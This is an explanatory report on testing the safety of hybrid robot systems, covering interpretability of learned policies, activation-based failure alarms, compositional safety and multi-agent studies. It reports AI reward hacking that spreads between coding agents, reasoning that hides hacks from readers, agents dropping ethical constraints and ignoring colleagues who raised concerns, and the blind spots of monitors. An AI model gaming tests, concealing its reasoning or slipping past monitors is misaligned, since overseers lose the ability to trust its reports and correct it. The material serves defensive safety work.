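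Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to work that can improve safety immediately or within 18 months. The team used to aim mainly at a full explanation of how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but its team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, a robot builder can reasonably use such a monitor as an extra reason to stop, but not as a reason to remove a gate.

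### Why a true account of the plan may not explain the movement

Suppose the orchestrator writes that the mug is dirty and needs rinsing before delivery, then sends the subgoal "rinse the mug", and the arm reaches for a bowl. Even if the orchestrator gave its complete and true reason for the subgoal, that reason does not explain the arm's movement, which the component chose from the subgoal and the camera image. If someone later asks the orchestrator why the arm reached for the bowl, it has to infer the cause from logs and images, like any other observer, and its answer may be fluent but wrong.

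Finding an instruction inside the component does not show that the component will follow it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five VLAs using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. The probes identified which kind of prompt a model had received with over 99% accuracy. Some prompts included prohibitions, yet π0.5 completed the forbidden task in 29 of 30 trials. A monitor that checked only whether the prohibition had reached the component would have found nothing wrong. To learn whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

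### Changing the pursuit of cheese

Researchers inspected the internals of one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region in the upper right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, first looked for a pattern in this behaviour. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split, and the network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances in the maze predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese still helped predict the outcome after the researchers accounted for the walking distance, which suggests that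 the network is more likely to go to cheese that is close by in the image.

The network therefore seems to have more than one goal, and the situation affects which one it pursues. A component trained to fetch mugs could likewise go to the mug when it is nearby but to the sink when the mug is far away. A proxy-separation test should put the mug at several distances.

Mini and colleagues then looked about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of values that correspond to positions in the maze. In 11 channels, the high values followed the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their values with values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels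 therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, by encoding where the cheese is.

Changing just one of the 32,768 activations was often enough to redirect the network. The researchers set a value in one channel to 5.5, and the network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It could not be sent everywhere this way. To measure their control, they took the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path to a square and calculated

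(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This is a kind of average probability per move. Across all the squares of small mazes, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the network would complete the path without a wrong move 2.6% of the time. Moving the real cheese gave better control than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

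They could also weaken the pursuit of cheese. They recorded the activations h in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector, v. They then changed the activations to

h′ = h + αv

Subtracting the cheese vector (α = −1) made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it (α = 1) had little effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the network there, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. Engineers therefore cannot assume that reversing an edit that strengthens a goal will weaken that goal.

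It is also debatable whether the cheese vector changes a goal. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. The network may still pursue any cheese it detects, but no longer detect this piece. The distinction would matter for a kitchen robot, because an edit that keeps it away from the sink by stopping it from detecting the sink could also make it hit the tap.

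### Reading a plan inside a game player

Some policies plan internally even though nobody gave them a planner. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game through reinforcement learning, without a separate world model.

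They looked for two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. "Never" was a possible answer to both. For each answer k, their probe multiplied the 32 activations at that square, h, by a list of learned weights, w_k:

score_k = w_k · h

The probe's prediction was the answer with the highest score. With five possible answers, the probe had only 160 weights, so it had little capacity to work out a plan itself. Similar probes trained on the board instead of the activations did much worse, so the agent had evidently computed the plan already. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plan that the probes read from its activations became more accurate.

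Adding the same weights to the agent's activations can also change its plan. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route and normally took the short one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer they edited. Similar edits to the route of a box worked 56% to 81% of the time. Random edits of about the same size succeeded much less often, although their results varied widely.

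In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read a similar agent's plan without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 held parts of the paths that the agent or the boxes would take. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced the share by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced it by 41.3%.

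Taufeeque and colleagues also partly explained how the plan forms. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another path take over. The researchers used this knowledge to make the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. The agent, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, then solved a 40 by 40 board. They found similar structures in four other networks, but could not explain 21 of the first network's channels.

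A robot that pushes cups around a table would be safer if engineers could read its next ten pushes in advance. Both Sokoban agents keep a separate set of activations for every square of the board, so researchers know where to look, but a controller for a robot's legs or hand has no such layout. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another game and another kind of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

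Engineers can also know a component's plan without knowing its goal. Activations that show the robot will push the mug to the sink do not show whether it is trying to get the mug there or just to reach the end of a familiar path. Engineers still need to test the robot in situations where those two goals would lead to different actions. Reading the plan could make those tests safer, because engineers could see the robot's choice and stop it before it moves.

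### Moving activity between tasks in a VLA

In many VLAs, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a second network, the action expert, produces the movements. To find out what each part contributes, Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activations while it successfully did task A. They then gave it task B in a different scene and, at every step, replaced some of its activations with the recorded ones.

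If the recorded activity represented a task in general terms, the robot might apply it to the new scene. If it represented positions, the robot would repeat its old path. To tell which happened, the researchers measured whether the new movements were more similar to those of task A or task B, and left out near ties:

| Model | Trials | Followed task A | Completed task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
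| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0% |

How ties are treated matters for some models, since near ties made up 60% of steps on X-VLA but only 0.3% on π0.5. The choice of measure matters too. GR00T followed task A only 6.7% of the time when the researchers compared the gripper's speed and direction.

The choice of layers also makes the π0.5 result less surprising. The model's action expert has 18 layers, and the researchers replaced the activity in layers 16 and 17, the last two if the count starts at zero. After that point, the new scene had little opportunity to affect the movement. The near-perfect replay shows that the activity in these layers specifies where the arm should go, but not that the VLA normally ignores where objects are.

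Using a real robot arm, Grant and colleagues transplanted internal activity between two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. The arm did the task the activity came from in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without a transplant, and only once in 48 trials with random activity of the same size. They then moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres. With the transplant, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, even when nothing was there. Without it, the arm went to the object's new position.

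The untouched policy therefore used the camera to adjust its movement, and only the recording was tied to fixed coordinates. Grant and colleagues argue that this tie explains why VLAs often fail after an object moves slightly. It may be part of the explanation, but their own robot arm adjusted when an object moved slightly, as did π0.5 in earlier behavioural tests. Those tests suggest that the larger problem is often that the VLA selects the wrong object or place.

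The evidence about where that selection happens is stronger. Without an instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of trials on the LIBERO tasks that share one scene. When the researchers copied activity from runs with the correct instruction into its vision-language part, success rose to 80%, compared with 90% in normal use. In four of the five VLAs, an edit at the positions that normally hold the instruction restored the right task, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part.

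In SmolVLA, transplants into the action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while transplants into the vision-language part mostly made it stall. These results suggest that the vision-language part selects the goal and the action expert holds the coordinates. But the division is incomplete. In π0.5, probes identified the goal correctly 76.4% of the time from the vision-language part and 62.6% of the time from the action expert.

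An engineer can use this to look for the fault when an arm reaches for the wrong object. The engineer copies activity from a successful run of the correct task, in the same scene, into the VLA's vision-language part. If the arm then goes to the right object, the VLA had probably selected the wrong goal. If it still goes to the wrong one, the fault probably lies in how the action expert turns the goal into a movement. The engineer would learn more from either result than from rereading the orchestrator's reasoning.

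Simplified versions of a component's activations can leave out information it needs to act. Grant and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a small number of features that people may be able to interpret. For π0.5, one version averaged the activity over the 50 upcoming movements and still captured over 95% of the variation it was trained to reproduce. But when the robot acted on this version, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The few per cent it missed included the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

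### An alarm that reads the activations

An engineer may not need to understand the activations to get a useful warning from them. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that estimates from a VLA's last layer whether the current attempt is failing. The researchers ran VLAs on a range of tasks and labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, without marking when the failure began. They then trained a small network, g, to give failed attempts higher scores. In one version, the score after t steps is

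s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

where e₁ is the set of activations at the first step, and σ converts each result into a number between 0 and 1. The alarm goes off when the score crosses a threshold that changes over the course of the attempt.

The researchers set the threshold using conformal prediction, the method that Ren and colleagues used to decide when a robot should ask for help. The threshold limits the share of successful attempts that set off a false alarm, as long as new attempts resemble those used to set it, but there is no such limit on how many failures the detector misses.

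On simulated tasks it had not trained on, the detector scored a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best other method reached 74%. The detector takes less than a millisecond, so it adds far less delay than a language model would.

This level of accuracy can still produce many false alarms. Suppose a team picks a threshold that catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 20% of successes. If the component fails in 10 of 100 attempts, the team gets 7 correct alarms and 18 false ones. It would make more sense for such an alarm to prompt the orchestrator to check again than to trigger an emergency stop.

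The warning time varies. *SAFE* measures it as the share of the attempt that has passed when the alarm goes off, and reports that alarms can come early, potentially before the failure. But in some of its examples, the alarm came after an object had slipped from the gripper or the robot had frozen. An alarm 10 seconds into a 20-second attempt leaves 10 seconds to respond, but it comes 2 seconds late if the mug slipped at 8 seconds. A team should therefore label the moment of failure in its own recordings and measure the warning time from that moment.

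The failures *SAFE* illustrates are fumbles, such as missed grasps and unstable movements. It does not test whether the detector would notice a robot that skilfully picks up the wrong object. The detector might not, because the robot's activations may look much like those of a robot correctly doing a task that calls for that object. The CoinRun agent that could ask for help had a similar weakness, since it rarely asked as it passed the coin.

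A detector might learn to recognize such cases if its training data included them. The best examples would be pairs of attempts with the same movement but different instructions, so that picking up the mug counts as a success in one and a failure in the other. A detector that relied only on signs of clumsy movement could not tell these apart. The instruction can be read from the late layers of the VLAs that Grant and colleagues studied, so those layers may contain the information needed to detect the mismatch. A team would have to test whether a small detector would learn to use it.

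### When a component writes before it moves

A VLA that writes out its reasoning seems easier to inspect. Before moving, the VLA in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* names its next step, such as picking up a tennis ball with the left hand, and then describes the motion, such as "left arm moves forward". The evidence that people can predict the robot's next movement from this text is only qualitative.

The VLA's better performance on long tasks shows that writing helps, but it doesn't show that the words before each movement cause it. The text might break a long task into manageable steps while the camera image still determines where the arm goes. The text might also be accurate without affecting the movement, if the same internal activity produces both.

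An engineer can start by comparing the text with the motor log. If the text describes the left arm moving forward but the log records the right arm moving, the text is wrong. If they agree, the engineer can keep the camera image and the orchestrator's instruction the same, replace "left hand" with "right hand" in the text before the VLA predicts its movement, and check which arm moves. The engineer can then replace the ball in the text with another object on the table. Rewording the text without changing its meaning should not affect the movement.

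The test should include scenes where the text conflicts with what the VLA learned to do in that scene. A VLA that ignores the orchestrator's request for the bowl may ignore its own written "pick up the bowl" for the same reason. In familiar scenes, the text and the movement would probably match even if the text had no effect on the movement.

If the arm reliably follows edited text, a gate in the harness can read a step such as "carry the mug over the laptop" and block it before the arm moves. Otherwise, the gate has to check the motor commands. The team should repeat the test after any further reinforcement learning, because a reward for completing the task does not directly train the VLA to keep its text accurate.

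## Judging the whole system from tests of its parts

Even if the kitchen robot's orchestrator, arm, monitors and collision controller each pass separate tests, the team can't conclude that the robot is safe. Two harmless abilities can be dangerous together, and a small chance of error at each step can add up to a large one over a long task.

### A proof with three capabilities

One component might be able to switch on a toaster but not handle water, while another can pour water but not work a switch. Neither could pour water into a live toaster on its own, so each would pass a test for that hazard. But an orchestrator that directs both could have the first switch on the toaster and the second pour water into it.

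Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turned this pattern into a theorem. Call the switching u₁, the pouring u₂ and the forbidden result f. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together make f possible. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything that the system can reach by applying the rules repeatedly:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

A set of capabilities is safe if its closure, which is everything that can be reached from it, does not contain the forbidden capability f. Each of the two sets is safe on its own, but their union is not. The proof depends on a rule that requires at least two capabilities to produce another. If every capability followed from just one other, then one of the parts could already reach alone anything the combined system could reach.

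The theorem shows that separate checks of the components can't guarantee that the whole system is safe, however carefully a team carries them out. It doesn't show that harm is likely, because the basic model contains no probabilities and covers everything a system could do, whether or not an orchestrator would ever choose to do it. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have long studied the same phenomenon, in which harmless permissions combine into dangerous ones.

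Spera found joint dependencies in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections of tool use. Many are harmless, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. The figure shows that joint dependencies are common in software agents, but it doesn't measure how often they are dangerous.

The theory does suggest a useful check against a list of minimal unsafe sets, which are combinations of capabilities that would become safe if any one capability were removed. A group of parts is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain one of these sets. Finding every such set is computationally hard in general, but checking a new component against a finished list is quick. For a kitchen, engineers could start the list by hand with water and live appliances, or sealed cans and a hot burner. The check will miss any unsafe combination that nobody has written a rule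 for.

Separate tests of the parts can support a guarantee about the whole system if they also specify how the parts fit together. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) showed this for components trained by reinforcement learning. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023) gives each component a set of states where it may start, a set where it must finish, a time limit and a minimum probability of finishing in time from any permitted start. If every finishing state of one component is a permitted start for the next, multiplying their minimum probabilities gives a minimum for the chain. For example, if two components each have a minimum of 95%, the chain succeeds at least 90% of the time.

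An orchestrator that writes free text can call a component from any state, so a gate would have to restrict calls to the permitted starting states. The guarantee also covers only what the specification mentions. For example, a robot can clean a mug as specified but get a laptop wet in the process, unless the specification rules that out.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task has 20 delegated steps, and the component does what the orchestrator asked in 98% of them. If errors are independent, the whole task goes as asked with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The other 33% of tasks contain at least one deviation. If monitors miss a share m of deviations, the share of tasks with an uncaught deviation is

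1 − (1 − 0.02m)²⁰

The result depends heavily on what the monitors miss. In this table, half of all deviations are of types that the first monitor can detect:

| Monitoring | Share missed (m) | Tasks with an uncaught deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 33% |
| One monitor that catches 90% of every type | 0.10 | 4% |
| One monitor that catches 90% of half the types and none of the rest | 0.55 | 20% |
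| Two such monitors with the same blind spot | 0.505 | 18% |
| Two such monitors, each covering the other's blind spot | 0.10 | 4% |

Adding a second copy of the same monitor therefore barely lowers the rate here, while adding a different kind of monitor cuts it by four fifths. For example, a water sensor would catch a splash that a language model comparing images from before and after a step might miss. An overall detection rate isn't enough to tell a team which row of the table applies to its system, so the team should measure detection separately for each type of deviation.

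Real errors are rarely independent. If the component fails at every step in one kitchen out of 50 and never elsewhere, it still carries out 98% of steps faithfully on average, but only 2% of tasks go wrong. Many deviations are also harmless. But 98% is optimistic for some components, because vision-language-action models (VLAs) often carry out a familiar task instead of the one requested.

To keep deviations to 1% of tasks without a monitor, each step would have to be faithful 99.95% of the time. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 trials in a row without a deviation. Few teams can run that many on a real robot, which is a good reason to limit the damage a deviation can do.

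### What happens when software agents share work

Most measurements of combined systems come from software agents. Even a single language model can become less safe in a harness. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to the same models with and without each of five scientific harnesses. They counted a request as receiving harmful help if at least one of three answers was harmful. Without a harness, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help with 2% of the requests. In three of the harnesses, it did so for 20%, 24% and 72%. The other two made little difference to GPT-5.2, and none of the five raised the rate for the newer GPT-6 Luna. The experiment did not show which part of a harness caused the change.

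Updates to a harness can also be safe alone but unsafe together. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent's prompts, skills, memory and tools evolve through ordinary use, with no attacker. They then tested pairs of updates that were each safe and useful alone. In their illustration, one update adds Bob to the people who may use stored bank accounts, and another stores a new account. Together, the updates let Bob use the new account, though nobody meant to give him access to it.

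On one benchmark, 22 of 157 pairs of updates failed jointly, compared with 2 of 11 on a second and 19 of 1,243 on a third. Eighteen sets of three updates were also unsafe together, even though each update and each pair was safe. The rates differ so much partly because the benchmarks supplied different kinds of pairs, so none of them predicts the rate for a robot. The results show that the failure in Spera's theorem occurs without anyone trying to cause it.

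A constraint can get lost when a task is divided among several agents. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with a group of agents that ran on the same model. In ten tasks the agents gave business advice, such as how a bank could earn more from loans, and in two they wrote software. Other models scored the advice on how well it served the client and how well it followed the published constitution for Claude models.

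With Claude Opus 4.1, groups of agents served the business goal better than single agents did, but followed the constitution less. On a scale from 1 to 7, the groups' advice scored 2.92 points lower for ethics. Single agents refused more often, which explained part of the gap, but it was still 2.27 points without the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them also found the groups' advice less ethical.

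The transcripts suggest this happened because managers split the work into narrow jobs, and any constraint left out of a job description tended to get lost. Agents also sometimes stopped emailing those that raised ethical concerns. In one run, a group had to build a news recommender that drew many views and avoided misinformation. One agent documented that aim, while another wrote code that ranked likely misinformation first. Misinformation made up 88% of the top 50 articles, compared with 20% when a single agent did the task. This looks more like poor coordination than a choice to mislead, but readers would see the same misinformation either way.

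A better model can reduce the problem. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap, measured here on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 for business advice. It fell from 0.15 to 0.01 in a hospital task where the software had to limit costs without missing cases of sepsis, but stayed at 0.14 for the news recommender. Shen and colleagues generally did not find the gap in two GPT models, one of which scored low on ethics even when tested alone. All of these models are now old, so the sizes of the gaps matter less than the fact that a better model nearly closed the gap in two tasks and left it unchanged in a third.

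Researchers disagree about how much the arrangement of the agents matters. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that interaction topology (who sees whose output, in what order, and who decides) matters more than the models do. They gave 5,760 invented credit applications to four agents with fixed roles, such as regulator and risk manager, and tried all 24 orders of the agents. With a small Llama model, approval rates ranged from 67% to above 95% depending on the order. Large models agreed with the agents before them more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors.

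Having the four agents vote separately removed the effect of order. But when the small model judged the votes, it approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. A 70-billion-parameter model in the same role still told good risks from bad ones.

That last result weakens the paper's claim that safety does not depend on the scale of the model. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the effect of order, 14 percentage points in one place and at least 21 in another for large models. Shen and colleagues, who sampled 90 ways of organizing their business advisers, found that structure made little difference and the choice of model made a large one. A team should vary both structure and model in its tests, because neither study justifies holding either one fixed.

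### When one agent learns to cheat

The experiment most like a hybrid includes an agent trained by reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small coding models with a test program that the models could fool, for example by adding a file that changed failed tests to passes. The researchers had first given the models invented documents that described such tricks as misaligned. They counted code as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak test program and failed a stricter one.

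Other models were shown ten passing submissions from one of these cheating agents, all for different tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 84.9% of its own submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Submissions from agents whose training left out either the documents or the reinforcement learning caused almost no cheating.

The cheating agent also passed the trick to other models through its plans, although it had been trained only to write code. All 13 models tested produced hacks on some problems when they carried out its plans. When the agent could revise its plan after failures, their hack rates ranged from 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 40.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. With an ordinary planner, no model's rate exceeded 1%.

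In the result most relevant to hybrids, orchestrators assigned tasks to one of four coders after seeing the coders' past work and how often it had passed. Several chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same model, although the orchestrators did not cheat themselves. A robot's orchestrator that chooses components by measured success could likewise send more work to an arm policy that has learned to hide a dirty mug from the camera.

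Hu and colleagues derived when a rare trick will spread as each agent learns from the last one's successes. Let k be the number of examples that an agent sees, θ the chance that it copies the trick when exactly one example contains it, and u the chance that it passes when no example does. The share of passing work that contains the trick is multiplied each time by roughly

R = kθ/u

With k = 5, θ = 0.2 and u = 0.5, R is 2, so a rare trick doubles its share every round. Having a verifier review the work first multiplies R by the ratio of its acceptance rate for hacks to its acceptance rate for other passing work. A verifier that accepts 10% of hacks and 80% of other passing work reduces R to 0.25, and the trick dies out. An orchestrator that stores successful plans for reuse faces a similar risk, so it should store a plan only after an independent check.

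In the experiments, verifiers blocked most hacks but also rejected some legitimate solutions. Most verifiers let more hacks through when they were told the tests had passed. A verifier for a robot should therefore judge the mug without first seeing the component's report of success.

### How close the comparison is

Hybrids and groups of language models share the features that caused these failures. One part divides the work, the others see only their own piece, and a measure of success determines which work continues. In some ways the risk is greater in a hybrid. A language model with a narrow job can still recognize an ethical problem and report it by email, even if nobody answers. A walking controller receives only a speed and a turning rate, so it cannot recognize or report a problem with where it is being sent.

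In other ways the comparison overstates the danger. An arm policy that no longer learns cannot pick up a trick from another component's work or persuade the orchestrator of anything. Two components could still share a trick if the same faulty critic trained both. The rates from chemistry, banking and coding should not be used to estimate a robot's safety, but the results justify testing for lost constraints, misleading success records and harmful combinations of updates.

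### The argument that planning in language is safer

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language agents make a catastrophe from loss of control less likely. They use "language agent" to mean a program that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps its goals, beliefs and plans in files as ordinary sentences.

A language agent can be given its goal in words, so it needs no reward function. In one example, researchers wanted a policy to stack a red brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The policy learned to flip the brick over. A language agent told to stack the bricks would know that flipping one does not count. People can also tell it that keys matter only for opening chests, or that colour matters and shape does not, even if the two always went together before. Since the agent's plan is in words, a person or another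 model can read it and stop it.

To illustrate the size of the effect, they start from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimates, which imply about a 10% chance of such a catastrophe if artificial general intelligence is developed. That figure falls to 1.9% or 0.05%, depending on how far language agents reduce the separate probabilities behind it. These lower figures illustrate their judgement and aren't based on measurements.

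Hybrid systems are difficult to inspect fully because only their higher-level plans are in language. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that language agents may struggle with physical know-how, and suggest adding modules that learn narrow tasks by reinforcement. The alignment problems of reinforcement learning then return inside those modules. Anyone can read the subgoal "rinse the mug", but reading it doesn't reveal whether the module learned to clean mugs or just to wet them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also warn that a future in which learned models move objects without stating their plans in words would be much less safe. Many vision-language-action models already work this way.

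A narrow module's limited reach is a good reason to doubt that it would cause the catastrophe the two philosophers had in mind, but it does little to rule out ordinary injuries. A controller for a robot's legs cannot plan to escape human control, and an orchestrator that detects a failure can stop using the controller. However, a robot arm can spill boiling water without a long-term plan, and the spill may be over before the orchestrator detects it.

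The language model might also have goals of its own. One reply is that the model doesn't know its answers drive an agent, and that any long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's readable memory. The first claim is weaker now, because today's orchestrators receive descriptions of their tools and robots. Some also learn by reinforcement which component to call, which gives them a reward to exploit. The second claim is still reasonable when a team keeps the model's weights fixed and reads the agent's memory.

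The written reasons may also differ from the real ones. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an experiment in which biased prompts led models to justify wrong answers without mentioning the bias. They reply that agents would not receive such prompts, and that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. In Hu and colleagues' later training runs, however, the written reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of hacks by the two Qwen models and nearly all of those by the Llama and Gemma models, although nothing rewarded concealment.

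A reader of the essay commented that a language model may also lack the concepts it needs to reason about the world as it changes. The model can then have trouble interpreting a goal stated in plain words, just as an arm policy has trouble in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Their remaining safeguard, a second model that grades each plan for danger, resembles the gates in LEASH, which reduced harm in tests on robots. The argument gives designers good reason to keep goals and plans in language wherever speed allows, but no reason to test the parts below that level less.

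### What a safety case should contain

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts their method to reinforcement learning, with a delivery vehicle as the example. According to the 2025 paper, a team cannot settle the requirements for the training data before it writes the reward, because the reward affects which states the agent explores.

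For whole systems, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, provide templates that allow for models that change after release. They argue that traditional safety cases, as in aviation, rely on stable designs and known failure modes, which AI systems often lack. A hybrid needs an argument about each component and another about how the components work together. For the kitchen robot, it might look like this:

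| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot works only on listed tasks in listed places | Written limits and the gates that enforce them | A request outside the limits that reaches a component |
| Every constraint reaches a part that can enforce it | The map of goal translations, with a test for each constraint | A constraint that appears in the plan and nowhere else |
| Each component pursues the intended goal | Proxy-separation and counterfactual instruction tests | Skilful pursuit of the wrong object or place |
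| The parts are safe in combination | Trials of the full system, and a list of dangerous combinations | Harm that no component caused alone |
| Monitors catch the remaining errors in time | Detection rates and warning times for each type of error | A type of error that no monitor detects |
| People can stop the robot safely | Trials of stopping at dangerous moments | A stop that drops a hot pan |

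The third column shows reviewers what to look for. A safety case should also state what rate of harm the team will accept and who accepted it, since no test can determine that rate. If evidence comes from a simulator, or from a vision-language-action (VLA) model when the robot uses a reward-trained policy, the case should explain why that evidence applies to the robot.

### What to test again after a change

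Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests of a scientific agent whenever its model, instructions, tools or orchestration change. For a hybrid, the change determines where to start:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New orchestrator | Its subgoals on old requests; component tests on new subgoals and sequences; refusals, questions and their thresholds; routing; response times |
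| New prompt or stored memory | Its subgoals on old requests; whether constraints survive; refusals; combinations with other recent updates |
| New or retrained component | Proxy-separation and instruction tests; permitted starting states; success records; thresholds of alarms that read its activations |
| New reward or critic | Checks for tricks before training, then every test for a retrained component |
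| New world model | Whether longer searches make plans worse; the reward model's scores for real outcomes |
| New tool or skill | The list of dangerous combinations; what the orchestrator does with it |
| New gate or monitor | Missed errors and false alarms by type; whether the robot can stop safely |
| New site, camera or sensor | Local rules; detection of hazards; every threshold set on old data |

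Every row should end with some trials of the complete system, because tests of the changed part alone can miss failures like those Zhang and colleagues found between updates. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten stored versions each of prompts, memories and tools, 1,300 combinations span at least two kinds, and one more memory adds 120. A team can start with the combinations that share an object, a permission or a constraint, and use a gate to check the others when they first occur.

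*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends building a standing set of tests from past failures and incidents, and blocking any release that does worse on them. It also suggests introducing updates in stages, with stricter rules for tools that can do more harm. A new orchestrator could first run alongside the old one, proposing subgoals without the robot acting on them. It could then direct the robot under supervision, with plastic cups and cold water, before it handles hot tea. The team should keep the old version ready to restore, along with the prompt, memory and thresholds it was tested with, because an old orchestrator with a new memory would also be untested.
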